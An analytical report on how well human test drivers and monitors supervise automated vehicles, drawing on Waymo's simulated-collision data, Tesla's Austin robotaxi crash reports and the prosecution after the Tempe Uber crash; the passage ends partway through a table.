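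### Federal crash reports

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since June 2021, under Standing General Order 2021-01. The order applies if the automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a test driver taking control just before impact does not exempt the company from reporting the crash.

NHTSA's third amendment to its crash reporting order took effect in June 2025. It gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and set a $1,000 property damage threshold for reporting minor ones.

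The order was still in force in June 2026, when the California State Assembly counted 927 reported crashes in the previous 12 months. Since 2021, companies had reported two deaths and 218 injury crashes, 183 of them minor and seven serious. These totals include driverless cars, so they are a poor measure of how well test drivers perform.

The California DMV requires permit holders to send it the full federal report for every reportable crash in the state. If NHTSA rescinds its reporting order, the DMV will keep applying the June 2025 version.

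The federal form records what kind of operator the vehicle had, if any, such as a test driver on board, a remote operator or no operator. It has no field for whether the driver was looking at the road, whether a driver monitoring system had given an alert, or how long the driver took to respond. A company can mention these details in its written account of the crash. For a crash like the one in Tempe, the standard entries would show that a test driver was present but not that she was looking down.

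California's DMV can ask for more, including camera footage and the ADS's steering and braking commands. After a crash, companies must also keep at least the preceding 30 seconds of the vehicle's sensor data for three years. The regulation's examples all concern the car and its surroundings, but the list is open-ended, so the DMV could also request video of the driver.

Thirty seconds of footage would have shown Vasquez's last look at her phone, but not that she had been looking down throughout the drive. An investigator needs footage of the whole trip to tell a momentary lapse from a habit.

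### Measures that describe the driver

To judge whether test drivers are reliable, a regulator should ask how long they take to respond, how often they respond late, and how many attention tests they miss. Many companies already have the equipment to collect all three.

Response time should start when an attentive driver could first have seen the hazard, not when the ADS recognised it or sounded an alert. It ends when the driver starts to brake or steer. An ADS that overlooks a pedestrian will not record the moment of danger correctly, so a reviewer has to find that moment in the video afterwards. The reviewer should not know which driver was in the car, and a second reviewer should check a sample.

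Companies should report the slowest 5 percent of drivers' response times as well as the average. Even then, the figures are hard to compare without knowing how much time each driver had to respond. A three-second response may be easily fast enough when a stopped lorry is far ahead, but far too slow when a child steps off the kerb.

Companies could count late takeovers, which look the same as timely ones in a disengagement report. A company could define a takeover as late if the driver starts braking less than half a second before the last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time. A car travelling at 25 mph needs about 23 feet to stop under full braking. A driver who starts braking 60 feet from a pedestrian therefore has about a second to spare, while one who starts at 30 feet has only 0.2 seconds and would be counted as late. Vasquez was about 1.1 seconds past the last moment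 at which full braking could have stopped the car short of Herzberg.

Late takeovers are more common than complete misses, so they give an earlier warning. If drivers respond late to 5 percent of dangerous failures and miss another 0.5 percent, 200 failures will produce about ten late takeovers and one miss. A company that tracked only misses might need years to notice that its drivers were getting worse.

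California DMV's new rules already require companies to report when the ADS brakes hard on roads with limits of 35 mph or more, including the distance to the object and how fast the car was approaching it. Recording the same two numbers when a test driver takes over would show roughly how much time was left before a collision. The DMV should not restrict these takeover reports to roads with limits of 35 mph or more, because SFMTA points out that San Francisco has virtually none apart from freeways, and pedestrians are mostly on slower streets.

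Response times and late takeovers leave out failures that nobody noticed. Planned challenges, such as the roadside signs and simulator failures described earlier, fill part of this gap because the company knows how many it presented. If Firm A's drivers missed none of 300 signs and Firm B's missed 24, Firm B's better disengagement rate would look much less reassuring. An outside body should choose or at least approve the challenges, since a company could get an excellent score by using signs that are very easy to spot.

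Any of these measures could also change how drivers behave. Drivers who know that the company counts late takeovers may intervene whenever they are in doubt, as Firm A's drivers did. This is mostly good during testing, but sudden unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision. Companies should therefore also report hard braking by the driver, and should not set a target for the total number of takeovers.

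Employees may worry about such data reaching the public, and companies will worry about lawsuits. A regulator does not need drivers' names for routine oversight. Each month, a company could report how many challenges its drivers faced and missed, how many takeovers were late, and the fleet's slowest response times. A company with only a few drivers could combine several months of data so that nobody could identify a driver's results.

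## Checking the record of crashes and interventions

Crash reports record a test driver's failures, and takeover reports do not show which takeovers prevented a collision. To judge the drivers, an outsider also needs to know what the car would have done if they had not taken over. Waymo has published an estimate of this for one year of its testing.

### Waymo's simulated collisions

In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles with a test driver in the driver's seat in the Phoenix metropolitan area, which includes Tempe. They drove by day and night, on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) counts every contact between these cars and anything else, however slight. It also covers 65,000 miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody behind the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020.

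Whenever a test driver switched off the ADS, Waymo simulated the next few seconds as if the driver had not done so:

1. The simulation starts from the car's recorded position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. It feeds the recorded sensor data to the software version the car was running that day.
2. Other road users follow the paths they actually took. If none of these paths overlaps with the car's simulated path, Waymo records no contact.
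3. If a path does overlap, a model of human behaviour replaces that road user's recorded movements, because a real person might have braked or swerved. The model includes a reaction time and limits on braking and steering.
4. If the two still touch, Waymo estimates the severity from the type of object, the speed and the angle of impact.

Twenty-nine takeovers, less than 0.1 percent of the total, led to simulated contact. The test drivers must therefore have switched off the ADS more than 29,000 times, or at least once every 210 miles on average. Waymo's total includes every switch-off, even routine ones, and only a tiny fraction were for safety.

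The cars also had 20 real contacts, one of them with nobody behind the wheel. Two of the 20 happened after a takeover and would have been moderately worse without it, so Schwall and colleagues count their simulated outcomes instead, for a total of 18 actual and 29 simulated events.

| Expected severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 14 | 16 |
| At least a 10% chance of a minor injury, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 |
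| The same, with an airbag deployed in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury | 0 | 0 |

### What Waymo's drivers prevented

With a test driver aboard, the cars would have had 46 contacts if no driver had ever taken over. The drivers prevented 27 of these (59 percent) and made two others milder. Their success depended heavily on the type of collision.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
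|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14, including the driverless one | 2 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Another vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the stopped car | 1 | 2 |

A driver waiting at a red light can do little about a car approaching from behind, and in all the actual rear-end collisions another vehicle struck Waymo's. Excluding rear-end collisions leaves 31 contacts. The drivers failed to affect four of these, or 13 percent. They made two collisions milder, and if both are among the 31, the drivers failed to prevent six, or 19 percent.

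This is probably the closest published figure to a miss probability for professional test drivers. Nobody staged the hazards, and the drivers were not waiting for a researcher's signal. The calculation also includes drivers who did nothing, because their collisions appear in the "actual" column, whereas California's takeover reports leave those collisions out.

The sample is small, however. With four failures in 31 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 percent. The hazards were also mostly other people's mistakes, such as running a stop sign or turning across the car's path. The record includes no failure like the one in Tempe, and no Waymo car struck a pedestrian or cyclist in any actual or simulated event. That is a good result for the software, but it gave the drivers almost no chance to show whether they would catch such a failure.

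Individual cases show what a driver can add. Late one night, a vehicle came towards a Waymo car on the wrong side of the road. In the simulation, the ADS braked fully and stopped in its lane, but the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph, so a stop button could not have averted this danger either.

In another case, an articulated lorry failed to stop at a stop sign. The simulated ADS predicted that the lorry would pull out and braked fully, but only slowed from 44 to 31 mph before the collision. In a third case, a vehicle turned left across the car's path at a junction. The simulated ADS slowed by 12 mph before the collision, which Waymo ranks as the most severe in the set.

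Schwall and colleagues do not report when the test drivers first saw these vehicles or how soon they reacted. A driver who avoided the lorry must have braked earlier or harder than the ADS, or steered. Publishing the drivers' response times would show whether they anticipated trouble or reacted at the last moment.

Such cases are rare for any one driver. The 29 simulated contacts amount to one every 210,000 miles. At an average of 25 mph, a driver would take about 8,400 hours to cover that distance, or roughly four years of full-time work. Most of the drivers still responded, which is evidence against the most pessimistic view of complacency. But they were switching off the ADS for other reasons at least once every 210 miles, so they had much more practice at taking control than at avoiding collisions.

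### Limits of the simulation

Waymo's human-behaviour models always give the same response to the same situation. Real people's responses vary, which matters most when an average driver would only just avoid a collision. Suppose Waymo simulates 1,000 takeovers after which an attentive driver behind would have braked in time, but 1 percent of real drivers would have been distracted. The simulations would show no collisions, although about ten of these situations would have ended in a collision. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations can miss collisions in this way and can also include collisions that a real person would have avoided.

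The severity estimates also leave out secondary collisions. Waymo notes that 99 percent of police-reported collisions between vehicles on comparable roads had either no second impact or one no worse than the first.

Even 6.1 million miles is too short a distance to measure how often serious crashes happen. None were recorded, but by the 3/n rule, we can be 95 percent confident only that they happen less than once every 2 million miles. Schwall and colleagues agree that their data cannot establish a rate for the more severe categories.

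Waymo also chose which year and place to publish data from, wrote the behaviour models and ran the analysis. It had good reasons for some choices, such as leaving out supervised miles from 2020 because the pandemic had changed traffic. But outsiders cannot rerun the simulations because the sensor data and models are proprietary.

Waymo's test drivers worked under better conditions than Uber's had. The company selected people with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving and fatigue, restricted their use of phones and continually monitored them for drowsiness. Schwall and colleagues expect such drivers to avoid collisions better than people driving ordinary cars, because they do not have to steer or navigate and can concentrate on hazards. Much of the research on vigilance suggests the opposite. The 2019 data cannot show which view is right because they do not compare test drivers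 with ordinary drivers in the same situations.

### Tesla's monitors in Austin

Tesla has released no comparable simulation for its robotaxi service in Austin, so the evidence there is mainly crash reports. The service began in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a human monitor in each. By mid-February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026).

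At first, nobody outside Tesla and the regulator could tell what had happened in the crashes. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* explains that Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems to redact all its crash descriptions as confidential business information. Tesla then refiled its reports without the redactions. In May 2026, Alvarez published all 17 descriptions, with their federal report numbers, in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*. Every crash involved a Model Y with a monitor aboard.

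| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit the car | 8 |
| The ADS drove or reversed into a stationary object | 5 |
| A remote operator drove into a stationary object | 2 |
| A dog ran into the car's path | 1 |
| The car hit a kerb while pulling over with a punctured tyre | 1 |

In seven of the first eight collisions, the Tesla was stopped or creeping forward. A pedicab clipped its mirror at a red light, for example, and the bicycle rack on a turning bus scraped its side. The most serious injury in the 17 reports also came from a collision like this. An SUV hit the Tesla from behind as the Tesla edged forward at 2 mph in a slip lane, and the monitor later reported pain and sought medical evaluation. The monitors could hardly have prevented these collisions, although a car that hesitates or creeps forward may confuse the driver behind it.

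The five crashes in which the ADS hit something stationary are a better test of the monitors. The table below estimates how far away a monitor would have had to recognise each danger, assuming 1.5 seconds to react, half a second to reach a stop button, and then full braking.

| Object | Speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical pole, while reversing | 1 mph | 3 feet |
| Kerb, while reversing | 2 mph | 6 feet |
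| Parked tow truck | 4 mph | 12 feet |
| Metal chain across a car park entrance | 6 mph | 19 feet |
| Trailer hitch sticking out into the street | 18 mph | 65 feet |

The first four distances are short, so the monitors probably had enough time if they could see the object and judge the gap, but doing so may have been difficult. The tow truck touched the car's left mirror, on the far side from the passenger seat, and two of the objects were behind the car. A chain is also hard to see. Some monitors may have noticed the danger and decided that hitting a kerb at 2 mph was not worth a sudden stop. Tesla's descriptions do not record what any of the monitors saw or did.

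The calculation assumes that the monitor was in the passenger seat, but news reports disagree about this. TechSpot and accounts of the first rides put the monitor there, while Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* puts a monitor behind the wheel in both crashes involving remote operators. The federal data do not show which is correct, because NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, which defines each entry in the crash files, has no category for the operator's seat. Tesla says in its own descriptions only that a monitor was present. This omission is serious because the seat determines which controls the monitor can reach.

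### When the remote operator made the mistake

In the two crashes under remote driving, the monitor's job was to supervise the remote operator. The first, the July 2025 collision with a metal fence, caused the only other injury in the 17 reports. In the second crash, in January 2026, the monitor asked for help with navigation. A remote operator took control of the stopped car and drove it straight into a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph.

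At that speed, a monitor who recognised the danger 29 feet from the barricade could have stopped the car in time, if the stop button also worked during remote driving. The monitor had just asked for help and may have assumed that the operator could see the barricade. The operator, watching through cameras, may have assumed that someone in the car would object.

The newsletter article *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) examined all five remote-driving crashes in the federal data. It found that Tesla had reported its ADS as engaged in all five and, in two of them, had not marked a remote operator in the relevant field. In those two, only the written description shows that a remote operator was involved. Someone who analysed only the coded fields would therefore blame the ADS for a human's mistake, and would blame the monitor for failing to correct the ADS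 rather than the remote operator.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has asked NHTSA to make its crash data show which level of automation was in use immediately before impact, not just at some point in the previous 30 seconds, and to separate remote driving from remote advice. Both changes would also help in assessing test drivers, since the current data do not reliably show whether a driver had taken control before impact.

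### After the monitors left

Motorhead counted 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal data from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. The crashes without a monitor first appeared in May 2026, about four months after Tesla began removing monitors. There were three a month from May through July, nine in August and six in September.

Motorhead calls this a surge and argues that the cars are becoming less safe, but the distance driven rose along with the number of crashes. Motorhead puts the total distance driven without monitors at nearly 2 million miles by the end of September. Combining this with the totals Tesla announced in July and early September gives a rough trend.

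| Period | Driverless crashes | Approximate miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to July | 9 | 380,000 | 42,000 |
| August | 9 | 620,000 | 69,000 |
| September | 6 | Nearly 1 million | About 160,000 |

On these figures, crashes per mile fell. I would not put much weight on this either, because the mileage totals come from different sources and their dates only roughly match the months. If the cars really drove nearly a million miles in September, they drove almost as far that month as in all the previous months combined.

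The severity of the crashes is just as hard to judge from the totals. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a crash that Tesla reported in September as a minor injury with hospitalisation. The car had driven over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph, and one of its two riders alleged that they had sought medical care.

According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla also began commercial service in Austin on 3 September with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. A test driver in one would have no ordinary way to take over. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified that the cars met federal standards.

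Tesla also tests Cybercabs that have a steering wheel and brake pedal, with a person supervising. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes by mid-November, four in driverless service in Austin and four under human supervision in Austin, Lehi, Philadelphia and Tampa. The four driverless crashes all happened at 5 mph or less, but one supervised Cybercab hit a car at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia, according to AutoSpies' *Tesla's Cybercab Is Already Racking Up The Crashes* (2026).

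The Philadelphia crash involved a test driver who had the controls within reach but very little time to react. At 53 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 220 feet to stop, even with the hardest braking the Tempe road allowed. Neither account describes what the driver saw or whether they braked, so it is unclear whether the driver missed a hazard or could not have avoided the collision.

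### Estimates of crashes per mile

Several outlets have estimated a crash rate from Tesla's crash counts. The best-known estimate, from Fortune (2026), is one crash about every 57,000 miles with monitors aboard. It divides 14 crashes by 800,000 miles, which was extrapolated to mid-January from the roughly 700,000 paid miles the fleet had covered by November. If the cars also drove many miles without a paying passenger, the true crash rate was lower.

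How Tesla's crash rate compares with that of human drivers depends on the baseline. TechSpot cites one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, or one every 200,000 after adjusting for unreported crashes. Fortune quotes Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles. At these rates, human drivers would have between 1.6 and 4 crashes over 800,000 miles. Tesla had 14, between 3.5 and 9 times as many.

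All three baselines probably omit some contacts as slight as those in Tesla's reports, since few human drivers would report, for example, a pedicab clipping their mirror. Schwall and colleagues raise the problem of underreporting in their own data, citing a federal estimate that 60 percent of crashes with only property damage go unreported to the police.

The answer also depends on which crashes are counted. All five collisions in which a vehicle under ADS control hit a stationary object had happened by mid-January, as had six of the collisions caused by other road users.

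| Crashes counted over 800,000 miles | Number | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| All that Tesla had reported | 14 | 57,000 |
| Without those in which another road user hit the car | 8 | 100,000 |
| Only those in which the ADS hit a stationary object | 5 | 160,000 |

The last row is the most relevant to how well the monitors supervised the ADS, but it would be unfair to compare it with a human baseline that counts crashes regardless of fault.

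Companies also revise their reports. Tesla first reported a July 2025 crash as property damage only, then added an injury and hospitalisation in December (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla also withdrew an earlier statement that airbags had deployed when a car hit the metal chain. NHTSA warns that the reports may be incomplete or unverified, that one crash can produce several reports, and that it does not adjust the totals for distance driven.

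### Why these rates cannot isolate the human

Even a perfectly accurate crash rate would not show how much the safety driver helped prevent crashes. In a hypothetical example, two fleets each have one crash per 100,000 miles that no safety driver could prevent, plus others that would happen if nobody intervened.

| | Fleet X | Fleet Y |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable crashes per 100,000 miles if nobody intervened | 10 | 1 |
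| Share that the supervisor misses | 5% | 50% |
| Total crashes with a supervisor | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total crashes without one | 11 | 2 |

The two fleets have the same record, but Fleet X has excellent supervisors and poor software, while Fleet Y has the reverse. Removing the supervisors would be disastrous for Fleet X but would barely affect Fleet Y. Telling the fleets apart requires knowing how many crashes the supervisors prevented, which federal crash reports omit.

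Comparing the same company's cars before and after it removes the supervisor can still mislead, though it seems to avoid this problem. Tesla's driverless cars had 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles, or about one every 83,000 miles, compared with one every 57,000 miles with monitors. Taken at face value, these figures would imply that the monitors were causing crashes.

Chance could explain much of the difference. If both groups had crashed at the same rate per mile, about 11 of the 38 crashes would have happened with monitors and 27 without, fairly close to the actual 14 and 24. The groups also differ in ways besides the monitors. The driverless miles came later, with newer software, and the service had expanded from Austin to Dallas and Houston. Tesla also decides when and where to remove a monitor, and presumably starts where it expects the car to do well.

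The Cybercab crashes are an even clearer example. The faster collision involved a supervised car, but it happened on a highway in a city where Tesla had no driverless service. A company keeps its test drivers for the roads and speeds that its software cannot yet handle reliably, so a supervised fleet may have worse crashes even when its drivers are preventing many others.

Tesla could answer the question much better by doing what Waymo did. It could simulate what would have happened without each stop or takeover by a monitor, and publish the results alongside the real crashes and the miles driven. An outside body could check a random sample of the simulations, including some in which Tesla found no contact.

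### How much credit the drivers have earned

The evidence in favor of test drivers comes mainly from Waymo. Its drivers prevented most of the collisions that developed ahead of or beside the car, without relying on a warning. If they failed in 13 percent of these cases, they reduced such collisions roughly eightfold, close to the tenfold reduction that process engineers usually credit to a person with far more time to respond. Five of the seven most severe events with a driver aboard reached that severity only in simulation. Among more than 29,000 takeovers, Schwall and colleagues identify none in which the driver caused a collision by intervening.

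Even so, drivers may not catch the ADS's own mistakes. They expect other motorists to run stop signs, and a vehicle pulling out is hard to ignore. They have much less reason to be ready for a system to misjudge a pedestrian without warning after weeks of good driving. In Austin, the ADS did make mistakes of its own, and monitors failed to stop it from hitting five stationary objects at low speed. That looks like a poor record, but without knowing how often monitors stopped the car successfully, we can't tell whether they missed half of the preventable collisions or one in a hundred.

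I think the evidence supports expecting a well-chosen, closely monitored test driver with full controls to prevent some collisions on roads like Waymo's. At the unfavourable end of the plausible range, such a driver would miss 30 percent of these hazards and reduce collisions only about threefold, so a developer should not assume a tenfold reduction without its own data. The evidence for a passenger-seat monitor is much weaker, and neither company's record justifies assuming that an unmonitored lone driver like Vasquez would do as well as Waymo's drivers.

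## Assigning responsibility when the driver misses a hazard

The test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was the only party convicted of a crime over Herzberg's death. Prosecutors cleared Uber of criminal liability in 2019, charged Vasquez in 2020 and accepted her guilty plea to a lesser offence in 2023. The case never went to trial, so no jury weighed her conduct against Uber's.

### The decision not to charge Uber

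The crash happened in Maricopa County, but the county attorney's office there had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk replied on 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019), but gave no reasons. She may have thought that Uber's decisions broke no criminal law, or that a prosecutor could not prove that they did. Her conclusion covered only the corporation, and she did not mention the managers who made those decisions.

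Polk thought the video of the collision probably gave a false picture of events, and her one recommendation was that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat should have seen, and when. The request was sensible, because NTSB investigators who visited the road at night found it better lit than it looked on video.

With Uber cleared, the Maricopa office no longer had a conflict of interest, so Polk returned the case to it for a decision on other charges. One office had decided whether to charge the company and another would decide whether to charge the driver, so neither had to compare the company's responsibility with the driver's.

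In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, described evidence that Uber had known about the danger. They wrote that a technical program manager at Uber told a Tempe detective after the crash that he had emailed his superiors two years earlier with ways to prevent inattention, and that they had rejected them. He also said that other operators had fallen asleep at work and that Uber had moved to one operator per car without an approved safety assessment.

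These are one employee's allegations, relayed by Vasquez's defence lawyers, and he conceded that Vasquez might share some of the blame. If they are true, Uber ignored a known risk, which goes further than the NTSB's conclusion that the company had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency. Criminal law generally treats ignoring a known risk as worse than failing to notice one.

### The charge and the plea

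Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 27 August 2020, according to court records cited by Insurance Journal (2020). Some accounts give the date as 15 September, when the county attorney's office announced the charge. She pleaded not guilty, as DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported, and the court released her with an ankle monitor.

Negligent homicide in Arizona requires a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. In 2021, Vasquez's lawyers filed an 83-page motion asking the court to send the case back to the grand jury. They argued that prosecutors had withheld evidence in her favour, including the program manager's call and the NTSB's findings about Uber. Phoenix New Times thought the motion made a strong case that Uber was more to blame than she was. The judge denied it, according to ABC15.

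On 28 July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) shows that the term began that day, so it was due to end in July 2026. The judge also ordered her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses, but did not set an amount.

The offence was "undesignated", so the court could later classify it as a felony or a misdemeanour. Until then, Arizona treats it as a misdemeanour for most purposes but as a felony for some, such as the right to own a gun. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reported that the offence could become a misdemeanour if the driver completed her probation.

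In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Recklessness is a more serious state of mind than negligence, but to prove endangerment the prosecution does not have to show that the defendant caused a death. The plea therefore meant that neither side had to argue about whether an attentive driver could have stopped in time.

At the hearing, prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Defence lawyer Albert Morrison said a crash was "not a question of if but when" once Uber had put Vasquez in the car without a second employee, and he asked for six months of unsupervised probation.

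### Which phone Vasquez was looking at

Vasquez's lawyers accept that a television show was playing during the drive but deny that she was watching it. They say that her personal phone was on the passenger seat, playing the show's sound through the car's speakers, and that she was looking down at her work phone, near her right knee, to follow messages from Uber on Slack, a workplace chat program.

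Some of the physical evidence supports the driver's lawyers. Police found the streaming app Hulu only on her personal phone. The lawyers say the cabin video shows her putting the black phone down by her knee at the start and picking up the gold one from the direction of the passenger seat after the crash. A detective had told the grand jury that she looked towards her knee at least 166 times, sometimes smiling or laughing. If the lawyers are right about the phones, the detective misidentified what she was looking at.

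Vasquez, however, told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and her company phone was on the passenger seat, and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. Her lawyers believe that police software at the time could not recover Slack messages, so the data from her phones could not show that she was reading any. Slack's own records might have helped, because an investigator could have compared the message times with the times she looked down.

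Prosecutors did not rebut the two-phone argument in their written reply. They called it an "alternative account of the events" that Vasquez was free to present at trial (quoted in Kratter and Morrison, 2022, *Demand For Dismissal*). The judge refused to send the case back to the grand jury, but that ruling did not settle which phone Vasquez was looking at, and because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided the question. The evidence clearly shows that she streamed a show throughout the drive and looked down for about a third of the drive. The claim that she was watching the show is plausible but was never tested in court.

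Uber's share of the blame depends partly on what it told its drivers to do. It banned them from using phones, but Vasquez's lawyers say it also required them to monitor Slack on a phone, reprimanded them for late replies, and encouraged them to listen to podcasts or shows to stay alert. If so, she could have streamed the show without breaking a rule, but monitoring Slack as required would have broken the phone ban. Such a ban would do little to prevent distraction, though the company could still cite it after a crash.

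### What the prosecutors and the NTSB wanted to know

Prosecutors had to decide whether Vasquez had broken a duty under criminal law. The NTSB investigated why the safety of the test had come to depend so heavily on one person's attention. The prosecution ended with Vasquez being sentenced, while the NTSB addressed its recommendations to Uber, two levels of government and an association of state officials.

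Grand juries and the NTSB both use the term "probable cause", but with different meanings. A grand jury can charge someone only if it finds probable cause, meaning enough evidence to justify a prosecution. In an NTSB report, the probable cause is the board's main explanation for an accident. Federal law bars the use of the board's reports in civil suits for damages.

Even so, the NTSB also put Vasquez's inattention first among the causes. Her lawyers played this down by pointing out that it appears only ninth and tenth in the board's list of findings, but the list is not in order of importance. It begins with factors that played no part in the crash, and its second finding is that the emergency response was adequate.

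The lawyers had a stronger argument about the standard of care. They argued that the grand jury had compared Vasquez with a reasonable person driving an ordinary car, when it should have compared her with one supervising an automated car. Research on complacency suggests that it is harder to stay attentive for hours when supervising than when driving.

A safety driver's distraction can be a gross deviation from reasonable care even if it is a typical result of complacency. Common behaviour can still be very careless, as speeding often is. The fact that such distraction is typical works better as an argument against Uber than as a defence of the driver, because the more typical a lapse is, the easier it is for an employer to foresee.

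### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level that operators needed to know, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

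In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The stall warning stopped when the nose was extremely high, because the computer rejected the readings, and returned whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

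Elish also writes that regulators certifying an autopilot consider it to have worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. Uber's design relied on a human in a similar way but gave its driver even less help, since the alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact.

Not every accident with a complex machine produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became widely known only after months of investigation, and because the technicians had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned.

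After the Tempe crash, news channels repeatedly showed the video of Vasquez, the safety driver, looking down. Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against Vasquez were possible. The danger was also visible through the windscreen, which made it easy to blame the driver. Before prosecutors charged Vasquez, Elish questioned whether anyone should have been given such a job.

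Much of the case fits her idea. Uber chose the task, the route and the software, removed the second person from the car and rarely checked the cameras. According to Vasquez's lawyers, Uber had also told its drivers that Volvo's automatic braking was always on, when it switched off in automated mode. A driver who believed this would have felt safer than she was, and paying more attention to the road would not have corrected her mistake.

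The comparison is weakest on attention, which Vasquez could control. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked vital information, and the Air France pilots had only minutes to make sense of contradictory alarms. Vasquez had a clear view, working brakes and training that included jaywalkers, and she needed only to look up. Even if she was reading work messages, she could have kept each downward glance short.

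The technology was also blamed. The NTSB published a detailed account of its faults, Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and Uber redesigned the software. The idea of a moral crumple zone therefore describes the criminal case better than the overall response to the crash. Elish was writing mainly about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability.

A driver can be responsible for a lapse that the company should have expected. Suppose a test driver has a one in 1,000 chance of being seriously distracted by a phone on any shift. Someone who works 200 shifts a year would be distracted this way about once in five years. A company with 254 such drivers, as many as Uber had in Tempe, would have about 51 distracted shifts a year, or one a week. Each driver could reasonably see the lapse as a rare personal failure, but the company should expect such lapses regularly and have another safeguard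 ready.

Blame can also shift to people outside the car. Elish suggests that Google's early test cars may have driven more cautiously than other motorists expected, which could explain why they were sometimes hit from behind. The driver behind usually gets the blame, even if the automated car's behaviour contributed to the collision.

### Who can be cited or sued

At the time of the crash, Arizona law required drivers to take due care to avoid hitting pedestrians and prohibited them from watching television or other images on a display while driving. These laws applied to Vasquez only if she was driving. County Attorney Allister Adel, whose office charged her, described her duty as that of any driver who "gets behind the wheel of a car", according to ABC15. Her lawyers argued that the software was driving. Because of her plea, the case produced no ruling on this question that could guide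 later cases.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether anyone in the Tempe driver's position can reasonably be expected to respond instantly. It classifies the car as Level 3, at which a human must take over when the system prompts them. The NTSB thought Uber was aiming for Level 4, at which the system should not need a human within the conditions it is designed for. But these levels describe how the finished product is supposed to work. While the system is a prototype, a test driver has to watch the road at either level, so the developer's instructions and the state's testing rules are a better guide to the driver's duty.

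Rules for test drivers differ between states and have changed since 2018. California's 2026 regulations, for example, specify what a test driver must watch. In California, the company holds the testing permit, so the state can restrict its testing even if prosecutors charge only the driver.

In a civil case, the company is usually the main defendant. American employers are generally liable for harm that employees negligently cause while doing their jobs, even if the employers did nothing wrong themselves. They can also be liable for their own negligence, such as poor training or supervision. An injured person can usually sue the employee as well, but the company is more likely to be able to pay.

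Herzberg's family settled with Uber ten days after the crash, so no civil court divided the fault among Uber, Vasquez and Herzberg, who had crossed outside a crosswalk. Vasquez's lawyers suspect that Uber settled quickly to avoid disclosing documents in a lawsuit. That is possible, but Uber also had an obvious reason to end a widely publicised dispute with a bereaved family.

A signed phone policy would not normally free a company from paying a victim, because an employee who breaks a rule while doing the job is usually still acting for the employer. The signed policy is more useful against a claim that the company itself was careless. It could also influence a prosecutor deciding whom to charge.

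### Records that prevent crashes and records that assign blame

According to Vasquez's lawyers, the Uber program manager called the company "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility". Developers can use the records they now keep on their test drivers either to limit their own liability or to take responsibility.

| Record | How it can prevent a crash | How it can shift blame to the driver |
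|---|---|---|
| Signed phone policy | Makes the rule clear | Proves that the driver knew the rule |
| Training record | Keeps unprepared drivers off the road | Proves that the company taught the driver what to do |
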